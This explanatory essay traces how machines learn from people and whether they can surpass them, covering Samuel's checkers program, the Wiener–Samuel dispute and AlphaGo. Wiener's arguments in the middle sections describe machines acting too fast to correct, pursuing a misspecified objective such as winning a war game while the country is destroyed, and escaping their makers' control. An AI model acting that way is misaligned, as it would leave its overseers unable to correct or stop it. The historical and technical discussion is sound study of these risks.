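# How machines learn from people, and whether they could come to outthink them

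## What it means for a machine to outthink its makers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that requires intelligence in people, such as playing chess, proving theorems, diagnosing infections or answering questions in ordinary language. To outthink people is to reach better answers or decisions than they do, either in one task or across nearly all intellectual work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether their intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. A machine with no inner life could still find a better chess move than a person, so researchers can study what machines achieve without settling whether they think.

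It is unclear where a machine would get the ability to outthink its makers. People design the system, write its code, supply the examples it learns from and mark its work. If everything in the machine came from people, it seems that it could not surpass them. Human pupils do overtake their teachers, but they can also draw on other books, other teachers and life outside the classroom. It is less obvious what a machine can draw on besides its makers.

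In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the prime numbers fall that had gone unproven since 1859. He developed the proof with an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model, and the work took six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He has said that Claude often "outpaced" him. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean community certified it within a day, according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician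 James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it.

The question matters for catastrophic risk because people may be unable to check or correct a system that reasons better than they do. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was already warning of this danger in 1960. If such a system acted harmfully, its makers might notice too late or find no way to stop it. Experts in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* describe this loss of control as the fundamental threat.

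### Three claims that people confuse

"Machines can beat us" may mean that a machine beats its own programmer, the best human at one task, or people at nearly all intellectual work. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the next.

The easiest way for a machine to outthink its makers is to beat its programmer. The person who wrote a chess program may play chess badly, so the program may only have to outdo one weak player. Even so, a win rules out the crudest account of the program's skill, that the programmer put in every move, because he couldn't have put in better play than his own.

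Beating the best human at one task is harder to explain, because no expert could have told the machine what to do. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did it, and so did AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A pocket calculator also beats any person at arithmetic without being more intelligent in any meaningful sense, an example from Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Alpöge's proof also counts, with two reservations: a person chose the approach, and a separate study claiming a proof appeared on the day of the announcement.

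Nobody has shown a machine that beats people at nearly all intellectual work. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, thinks one is coming. According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, he argued from the Riemann proof that AI models are now held back by "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than intelligence, so AI will probably end up far ahead of the best humans in nearly every field. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one result. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answer, which it cannot do for a judge's ruling or a minister's budget. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News in September 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. She said this before the proof, but a single proof would not by itself contradict her.

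People also make the opposite mistake of discounting each success once it has happened. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" whenever a machine crosses them. It helps to define the claims beforehand. Then, regardless of how people regarded Go before the win, a machine's victory counts fully as evidence that it can outthink people at one task, but very little as evidence that it can do so at every task.

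### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms all people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about such an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s. The definition here is close to the one in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The petition has more than 71,000 signatures and calls for a ban on developing such systems until there is broad scientific consensus that doing so will be safe, and strong public support. The institute's announcement of the campaign used a lower threshold, "most cognitive tasks".

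*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence more strictly, as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The report lists AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as systems that do not qualify. It illustrates the standard with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because, with unlimited technology, they could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer.

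The two definitions differ because a machine could beat every individual at everything and still lose to a whole research field, which knows far more than any of its members. There is no universally agreed threshold, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Both definitions also assume that intelligence has something like a single scale, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against that assumption.

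The term "super intelligence" has also become less reliable. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US executive agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", with the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX have since used the phrase on calls with investors, Tom's Guide reported. A headline about super intelligence from late 2026 may therefore be about an ordinary chatbot.

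### What a machine can have more of

Everyday machines already exceed people in speed, memory and accuracy at some tasks. A phone can compare a great many routes across a city in seconds, a supermarket till holds the price of every item in the shop, and a calculator can multiply long numbers all day without a mistake. Machines can also be copied, which is perhaps their least human advantage. When a company improves the spelling corrector on its phones, millions of phones can have the better version by the next morning, while every child has to learn to spell from the beginning.

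Genewein and colleagues list similar advantages and argue that they grow as computers improve. Language models can already take in several books in seconds. An AI system's memory can also be copied along with it, so the new copy starts with everything the old one had picked up. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to work on a single fluid-flow problem, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If each agent worked for one day, their combined working time would total about 27 years, though this helps only as far as the problem can be divided into parts.

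Doing the same thing faster can amount to doing something new. In 1977 Kenneth Appel, Wolfgang Haken and John Koch published a computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share one. Mathematicians had tried to prove this without computers for over a hundred years. They understood the method used in the proof but could not have carried it out by hand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parts of the computer's work are too complex for mathematicians to verify without a computer.

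More computing does not remove every limit, however. Faster thinking cannot replace a measurement that nobody has taken, and experiments on living things, economies or the weather, such as a drug trial that follows patients for five years, run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough.

### How a machine learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. A single unit does very little, but a network with millions or billions of weights can turn a photograph into the word "cat" or a chess position into a move.

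Training sets the network's weights, which usually start out random. A program feeds the network an example and measures how far the output is from the target. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would shrink or enlarge the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers write the training program but not the weights, and they can't simply read the weights to find out what the network has learned. So a programmer may have no idea why the machine chose a particular move.

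A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further afterwards. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris". If the model gives "Paris" probability p, its penalty is −ln p (the negative natural logarithm of p), which is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty over a vast body of text, most of it written by people. The model writes by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and predicting again.

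This first stage is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what people did in recorded examples. A chess network can learn the same way, by predicting the move a human player chose in each position. The puzzle is hardest here because training penalizes the network for every departure from the human's choice, including those that would have won the game.

Reinforcement learning works without human examples. The system tries something and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. Suppose a program in a maze gains 1 point for reaching the exit and loses 0.01 for each step. It scores 0.6 if it exits after 40 steps and 0.8 if it exits after 20, so training favours the shorter route, although nobody showed the program any route. Training is harder when the reward comes long after the step that deserved it, and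 the program has to spend some attempts on turnings that look worse, in case one of them proves better.

Search means examining many possible continuations before choosing one. In a game with 30 legal moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead involves 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play, and looking six ahead involves 729 million. Computing power soon runs out at that rate. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently. A neural network can help by proposing a few promising moves for the search to test. The move chosen after this testing may be better than the network's first guess, which is one way a system could surpass the examples it learned from.

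### Four ways ability passes from people to machines

People can teach a machine through written rules, recorded examples, judgements, or tests and goals it can practise against. These methods differ in how far the machine could surpass human ability.

Written rules contain what an expert can put into words. MYCIN, an early medical program, applied rules that its builders had gathered from interviews with diagnosticians. It could diagnose bacterial infections of the blood almost as well as the experts, but it had no other skills. A machine can still surpass the people who wrote its rules by following those rules further than they could, as happened with the map colours.

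Recorded examples also capture what experts can do but can't explain. A strong chess player often can't say why a move looks right, but the move is in the record. Learning from these examples seems to limit a machine more than the other methods do, since it is trained to match whatever people did. The limit may be a little higher than it seems, because a record of many thousands of players contains more than any one of them knows.

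Judging work takes less skill than producing it. A diner can tell which of two soups is better without being able to cook either. When a machine learns from judgements, a person compares two outputs and picks the better one, and training makes outputs like it more likely. The machine may therefore come to produce work that its judges could not. But what it learns depends on their preferences, so where they reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will push it toward the wrong answer.

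When a machine learns from tests and goals, people need to know only what counts as success. They may supply the rules of a game, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct, and leave the machine to practise. In games, it can practise through self-play, in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that, given a well-defined objective, a system can overtake people without copying them, whether it improves by playing against itself, by keeping the best of many variations or by trying things out at length in a simulated world. The claim depends on the objective being well defined, as it is in Go, where the rules determine who has won. No such rules exist for judging good government or a happy childhood.

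Many systems combine these ways of learning. A language model may learn first from text that people wrote, then from human judgements of its answers, and then from practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, so it can take some work to find out which of these enabled it to outthink its makers.

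## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute it started

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, taught computers to play checkers in his spare time. He had a program running in 1952 and a version that learned by 1955, and he showed it on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. The program was simple enough that a reader can follow nearly every step.

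Samuel preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules left him free to concentrate on learning. He also considered neural networks, which he thought should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks of the day were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. He instead built a narrower program that he could get working on the computer he had.

### How the program chose a move

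No computer could play checkers by working out every possible game. Samuel estimated that this would mean considering about 10⁴⁰ moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three billion moves a second. His program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. In the opening it usually looked three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. If a capture was pending, it kept going, up to 20 moves, because counting the pieces halfway through an exchange would have been misleading.

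The program worked backward from the end of each line of play, assuming that it would pick the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent would pick the lowest. It couldn't just head for the position with the highest score, since the opponent would have to cooperate. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +8 and −5, and another allows replies that lead to +2 and +1. The program plays the second move, because the worst it can then get is +1.

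The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f compares the two sides on one feature of the board, such as how many squares a side can move to or how many of its kings stand in the centre. Each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts and whether it counts for or against. The program could judge a position well only if these weights were good, and Samuel didn't know what they should be.

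### How it learned

The simpler of the two methods Samuel tried was rote memory. The program saved positions from its games along with the scores it had worked out by looking ahead. If a saved position turned up three moves ahead in a later game, its score already accounted for three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could then save that better score and build on it in later games.

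This caused a problem. Two kings nearly always beat one, so if the program had stored all those positions, every move would lead to a win, and it might never actually win. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for each move between the current position and the one scored, so that a near win was worth more than a distant one. He also had the program delete positions it rarely used. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played a very good opening and recognized most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to improve its middle game much.

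Memory helps only when the same position comes up again, whereas a good set of weights also applies to new positions. For his second method, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each of its moves, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta, so Alpha's next opponent was harder to beat. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to move it away from a set of weights that no small change could improve.

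Alpha's own scores were the only evidence of whether its weights were wrong, so Samuel used later scores to correct earlier ones. Even with poor weights, a score that comes from looking ahead is more reliable than a score of the current board, because it reflects some of the position's consequences. The method is an early form of reinforcement learning.

Suppose Alpha scores a position at +50,000. After Alpha and Beta have each moved, it looks ahead from the new position and gets +20,000. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is −30,000, so the first score was too high. Features that had counted against Alpha were a fair warning, and features that had counted in its favour were misleading. For each feature Alpha kept a number C, between −1 and 1, that tracked how often the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta. It updated C as a running average:

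new C = old C + (s − old C)/N

Here s is +1 if the signs agree and −1 if they don't. N starts at 16 and rises in steps to 256 as the feature gets more use, so later evidence moves C less. If two features both have C = 0.20 and N = 16, C rises to 0.20 + 0.80/16 = 0.25 for the one that counted against Alpha and falls to 0.20 − 1.20/16 = 0.125 for the one that counted in its favour.

The weights depended on C. In the list Samuel printed after 42 games, every weight was a power of two, and the exponent works out to about 40 times C. On that scale, if the leading feature does not change, the first feature's weight rises from 2⁸ = 256 to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the second's falls from 256 to 2⁵ = 32. When C fell below zero, the program reversed the feature's sign. It ignored very small values of delta and made larger corrections when one side had gained a piece or was almost sure to win.

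One exchange of moves could change a weight a great deal, and Alpha played erratically in the first series of 28 games. It lost four of its first seven games, and Samuel called the play "extremely poor". One cause was that when Alpha's position improved because the opponent had blundered, the program corrected its weights as if they had been at fault. Samuel made such corrections smaller and introduced new features less often. Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games in a second series, drew six and lost four. That record probably overstates how well it played, since a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights for part of the series.

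### What Samuel supplied and what the program found

Samuel supplied the rules, the look-ahead, the learning procedure and a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He also supplied the goal by fixing the piece advantage, which the program could not alter. Had he reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play "give-away" checkers, getting better and better at losing its pieces. He refused to give it standard openings or other expert knowledge because he was studying learning, not trying to build a champion.

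The program found the signs and weights, and it chose which features to keep. After 13 or 14 games of the second series, many features proved to have started with the wrong sign, and the program reversed them. By the end of 42 games it had made 1,039 sets of adjustments. The largest weight belonged to a combination of mobility and control of the centre, and the next largest to kings in the centre. The program had discarded a feature for threatened forks, in which one piece attacks two others, after adjusting it 400 times.

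The program never invented a feature, however. Samuel wanted it to, but he found no satisfactory way to make it do so. His list of features also lacked some ideas that expert players seemed to use, because he had been unable to define them. The program could use the list better than he could, but it had no way to detect what he had left out.

### How well it played

If every move took the full half-minute that Samuel usually allowed, ten hours of practice comes to only 1,200 moves, or fewer than 20 games of average length. Fairly good amateurs who played the program partway through the first series called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of the series it seemed to be approaching the level of a better-than-average player. It still couldn't win with two kings against one in a corner, an ending the rote-memory program would have handled better.

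The mathematician Norbert Wiener gives the best account of the program's games against Samuel in *God and Golem, Inc* (preface dated 1963). He writes that after a day or so of learning, the machine beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period. Samuel said he was no checkers expert, and with some instruction and practice he learned to beat it. The program evidently kept improving, because *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported that by then it consistently beat him. The 1959 claim therefore holds up, although Samuel was a weak opponent.

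The program's record against stronger players is much less impressive. In 1962 it won a single game against Robert Nealey, a Connecticut player billed as a former state champion. The game became famous, and according to the biographical article *Arthur Lee Samuel*, Nealey annotated it for publication. He came out ahead in a rematch the next year. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world title. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel described greatly improved play but conceded that the program still could not outplay masters.

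Chinook, a checkers program that Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began in 1989, relied on deep search, weights tuned by hand, and huge tables of solved endings, rather than the learning that Samuel expected a program would need to beat everyone. It lost a world championship match in 1992 to Marion Tinsley, who had barely lost a game in forty years, though it won two games against him. It took the title in 1994, when Tinsley fell ill and withdrew after six draws. In 2007 Schaeffer's group announced in *Science* that they had solved checkers. The game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and a program that uses their solution cannot lose.

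A machine therefore does not need to learn to surpass the best human at a game. Chinook's builders wrote its method of judging positions by hand, and none of them could have beaten Tinsley. Self-play eventually produced champions in other games, most famously AlphaGo Zero in Go, but it took far more computation than Samuel's computer could have done.

### Wiener's warning

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and he saw Samuel's program as more than a clever amateur player. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science* that May, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put in. He thought this belief gave people false comfort, because it seems to imply that we can always step in and change what a machine does. He argued that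 "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous.

Wiener used the checkers program as evidence. By his count, it needed 10 to 20 hours before it could beat the man who programmed it. People who had played it reported originality in its tactics and even in how it weighted its strategy. Wiener concluded that such machines escape "the completely effective control" of their maker.

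Wiener's argument about speed applies even if machines are unoriginal and no cleverer than people. He allowed that people may, in principle, be able to understand any machine they build, but a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it is doing. Criticism would then come too late to prevent the damage. He compared this to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car hits the wall before he brakes. An off switch is not enough, because the operator may not know until too late that he ought to use it.

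A second danger is that the machine does exactly what its owner asked. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles. His more serious example was a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war. It would have to train on war games because there could be no real wars to learn from, and if the scoring rules didn't match what the country wanted, it might win on points while the country was destroyed. Wiener wrote that since we can't interfere efficiently with such a fast machine once it has started, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really want.

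He also compared the machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave who obeys but is also intelligent enough to help, and Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have ruled their duller Roman masters. Wiener did not think machines were close to this. He expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

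### Samuel's reply and its ancestry

Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in an article titled as a refutation. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in an extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*. He added that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the same sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" included. According to Samuel, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. He argued that anyone who denies this must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

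This is surprising coming from Samuel, because a year earlier he had advertised that the correct signs and weights were "unknown and unspecified" when his program began to learn.

The argument goes back to the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Lovelace wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas about the engine, but she thought it might one day compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form.

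Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, replied to her in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He asked how anyone can be sure that their original work didn't grow from a seed planted by teaching. He then considered the weaker claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly or not at all. The claim rests on the mistaken assumption that when people learn a fact, they immediately know everything that follows from it.

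Turing expected some readers to say that the surprise came from his own creative act and did the machine no credit. He answered that one could say the same when a person or a book surprises us. Later in the paper he proposed a machine that would learn as a child does. He predicted that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, which would make Lovelace's view of what machines can do look strange. Nine years later, Samuel built something quite close to this on a small scale, but he still agreed with Lovelace.

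### What "put in" can mean

Samuel and Wiener could both be right about the same program, because "put in" can refer to the procedure or to the result. Samuel put in the procedure by writing the rule for adjusting weights, the list of features and the goal. His instructions and the moves of the computer's opponents determined everything it did. But he did not put in the weights it ended with. Many of the initial weights had the wrong sign, and the program reversed them.

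Samuel's choice between magic and mechanical people leaves out cases like his own checkers program. A person can write instructions without knowing where they lead, and without any magic, just as someone can set up an equation and then struggle to solve it.

Wiener made nearly this distinction when he returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc*. He granted that "in one sense" the designer had built in the machine's intelligence. But if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, Wiener argued, he should have had no difficulty defeating it, and for a time he couldn't beat it. This is a good argument, but it proves a little less than Wiener thought. A designer might understand exactly how a program picks its moves and still lose because he can't do the same work in his head during his turn. Samuel himself gave this explanation, telling Burck that the program beat him through perfect memory,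 accuracy and speed, which let it complete in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years.

With that explanation, Samuel conceded a good deal to Wiener. Wiener's argument about speed requires only that a machine act faster than people can follow, and Samuel agreed that this one did. In the bottle factory example, the machine causes trouble by carrying out its owner's stated intention exactly. It needs no will of its own, so the problem remains even if machines have only the intentions we give them.

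Samuel is more convincing about the slave. A slave has wishes that conflict with his master's before he receives any order, and the checkers program had nothing like them. It could not come to prefer another goal, however well it played, because Samuel had fixed piece advantage as its goal and the learning procedure couldn't change that. Wiener gave no reason to think that greater intelligence alone would produce such wishes. His comparison works better as a point about the master, who may do whatever a cleverer adviser recommends because he can't judge the advice.

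### Samuel's later view of Wiener

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (1962), he called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told Burck that teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to take a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding, than the intelligence the machine is to simulate. He concluded that people would have to understand more and more to build better machines, and so would stay on top. His own program is an awkward example for this argument, because it beat him at checkers, which he understood only moderately, although he understood computers very well. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack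 on the same night.

In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani asked Samuel to comment on an older essay in which Wiener had been calmer about machines. Samuel (1981) praised the essay as level-headed but complained that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He regretted that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". In a draft of the same comments, he wrote that people who shared Wiener's outlook did civilization a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

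By 1981 computers had certainly done more good than harm, but this was weak evidence against Wiener, because his worst cases involved fast learning machines in charge of important decisions, and hardly any of those existed yet. Samuel also observed that Wiener had earlier been calm because he believed computers would always be far less complex than the brain. New chips had greatly narrowed that gap, Samuel wrote, and computers could now be expected to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. He feared that learning this would only have made Wiener's obsession worse.

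## AlphaGo with human games and AlphaGo Zero without them

Samuel refused to give his checkers program expert knowledge, so his results could not show how much that knowledge would have helped. Later researchers trained game programs both with and without human examples. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports an early comparison in backgammon. Tesauro's program Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and used some hand-made features, which are measurements of the board that experts consider important. It reached a strong intermediate level and won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad.

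TD-Gammon, his next program, learned without expert games. It started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. After each move, the training procedure shifted the program's previous estimate of the result toward its new one, much as Samuel had done. It played so badly at first that some games lasted thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. But after 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's features, TD-Gammon surpassed every earlier program, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. The experts' concepts helped, but TD-Gammon learned to use them better through self-play than Neurogammon had from the experts' games.

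Tesauro suspected that dice made this easier because they push a program into varied positions. He warned that in a game without dice, a program that plays only itself might explore a narrow range of positions and settle on a horrible strategy that fails against other opponents.

### How AlphaGo learned

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games. Looking ahead had worked in checkers and chess because programs could score the positions they reached, but many researchers believed that no program could score Go positions well.

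*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explained how DeepMind's AlphaGo overcame the problem. The team first trained a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, to imitate people by predicting the moves they had made in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network.

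The team then copied this network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself, chosen at random so that it would not adapt to a single opponent. Training made the copy's moves more likely if it had won the game and less likely if it had lost. The copy then beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Both had the same design and starting weights, so the improvement came from self-play. The copy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program of good amateur strength, without looking ahead. An earlier network that had only learned to imitate people won 11% of its games against Pachi.

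AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained one on complete human games, its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The network had memorized the results of the training games, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share a result. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on the training positions.

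During a match, AlphaGo used these networks in a tree search. Each pass of the search starts at the current position and follows one line of play. At every step it picks the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier passes through that move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and u is a bonus:

u ∝ P/(1 + N)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose move A has P = 0.6, move B has P = 0.1, both start with Q = 0, and the constant of proportionality is 1. The search begins with A. If A's average result, Q, is still 0 after six tries, its total is 0.6/7, or about 0.09. That is less than B's 0.1, so the search tries B next. If B leads to better positions, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it, even though the policy network rated it unlikely.

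When a pass reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast game played from there to the end. It uses this average to update Q for every move that led to that position. After thousands of passes, it plays the move it has tried most often.

AlphaGo took P from the network that imitated people, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the imitating network worked better in the search, presumably because people choose among a range of promising moves, while self-play had concentrated on a single best one. Human games therefore still influenced which moves AlphaGo examined, and self-play contributed mainly through the value network.

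In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

### Lee Sedol and move 37

In March 2016 an improved version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. The most famous move of the match was move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which at first baffled professionals watching the game. David Silver, who led the project, later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

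AlphaGo played move 37 because its search kept finding that the move led to good positions. Imitation of expert play can't explain the choice, because the network trained to imitate people gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own, the 78th, after which AlphaGo played badly. The program could still make mistakes in unusual positions.

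### Learning without human games

DeepMind next built AlphaGo Zero, a version trained without any human games. In announcing it, DeepMind (2017) explained that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems.

AlphaGo Zero has a single network that outputs p, a probability for every move, and v, an estimate between −1 and 1 of whether the player to move will win. The network's weights start out random. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a training cycle in which the network learns from its own search.

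The program chooses each move of a self-play game by running 1,600 passes of search, guided by the network. The search produces its own probabilities, π, based on how often it tried each move. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does, because p is a guess from the current position alone, while the search looks several moves ahead and may reveal mistakes in that guess. The program saves each position with its π and, once the game is over, the winner. Training then adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and to predict the winner more accurately. The next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves, which the network then learns to imitate.

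Training lowers this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures how badly the network predicted the winner, where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. If the player won, the term is 0.16 for a v of 0.6 and 2.25 for a v of −0.5.

The term −πᵀ log p measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. It multiplies π for each move by the natural logarithm of p, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Suppose the search gave two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the network gave them 0.2 and 0.8. The term is 1.19 and would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the network matched the search. If π were 1 for a single move, the term would be the same −ln p penalty that trains a language model. So AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search.

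In the last term, θ stands for all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The constant c is 0.0001. The term slightly penalizes large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorize its examples.

Go has no dice to vary the games, so the team added randomness. They mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, and the program chose each of the first 30 moves of a game at random in proportion to π. Each new network also played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. This was a stricter version of Samuel's rule for copying Alpha's weights to Beta.

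### What the human games were worth

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialized chips, while its opponent used 48.

The 100–0 score partly reflects AlphaGo Zero's better network design, so it doesn't isolate the effect of learning from human games. Silver and colleagues tested the designs on identical data and found that two of the changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

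A better comparison is with a second network, which had the same design as AlphaGo Zero's but learned to predict human moves. It played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The human-taught network still predicted professionals' moves more accurately, choosing the same move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. However, it had learned from amateur games, and a network that learned only from the best professionals might have played better.

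The team then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and rated it against earlier versions.

| Program | Human games in training? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, as it played Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, as it played Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by learning from human games and used hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, which suggests that the human games, the hand-made features, or both limited how well Master played.

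The last row of the table shows how much AlphaGo Zero's network had learned from the search. Without looking ahead, the network played nearly as well as the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui. Adding search raised its rating by more than 2,000 points.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. Over the three days, it found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later it more often played variations that were new to them. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that human players learn early. Even after 40 days, its network chose the same move as professionals in 51.3% of positions, so many of the professionals' moves were evidently good.

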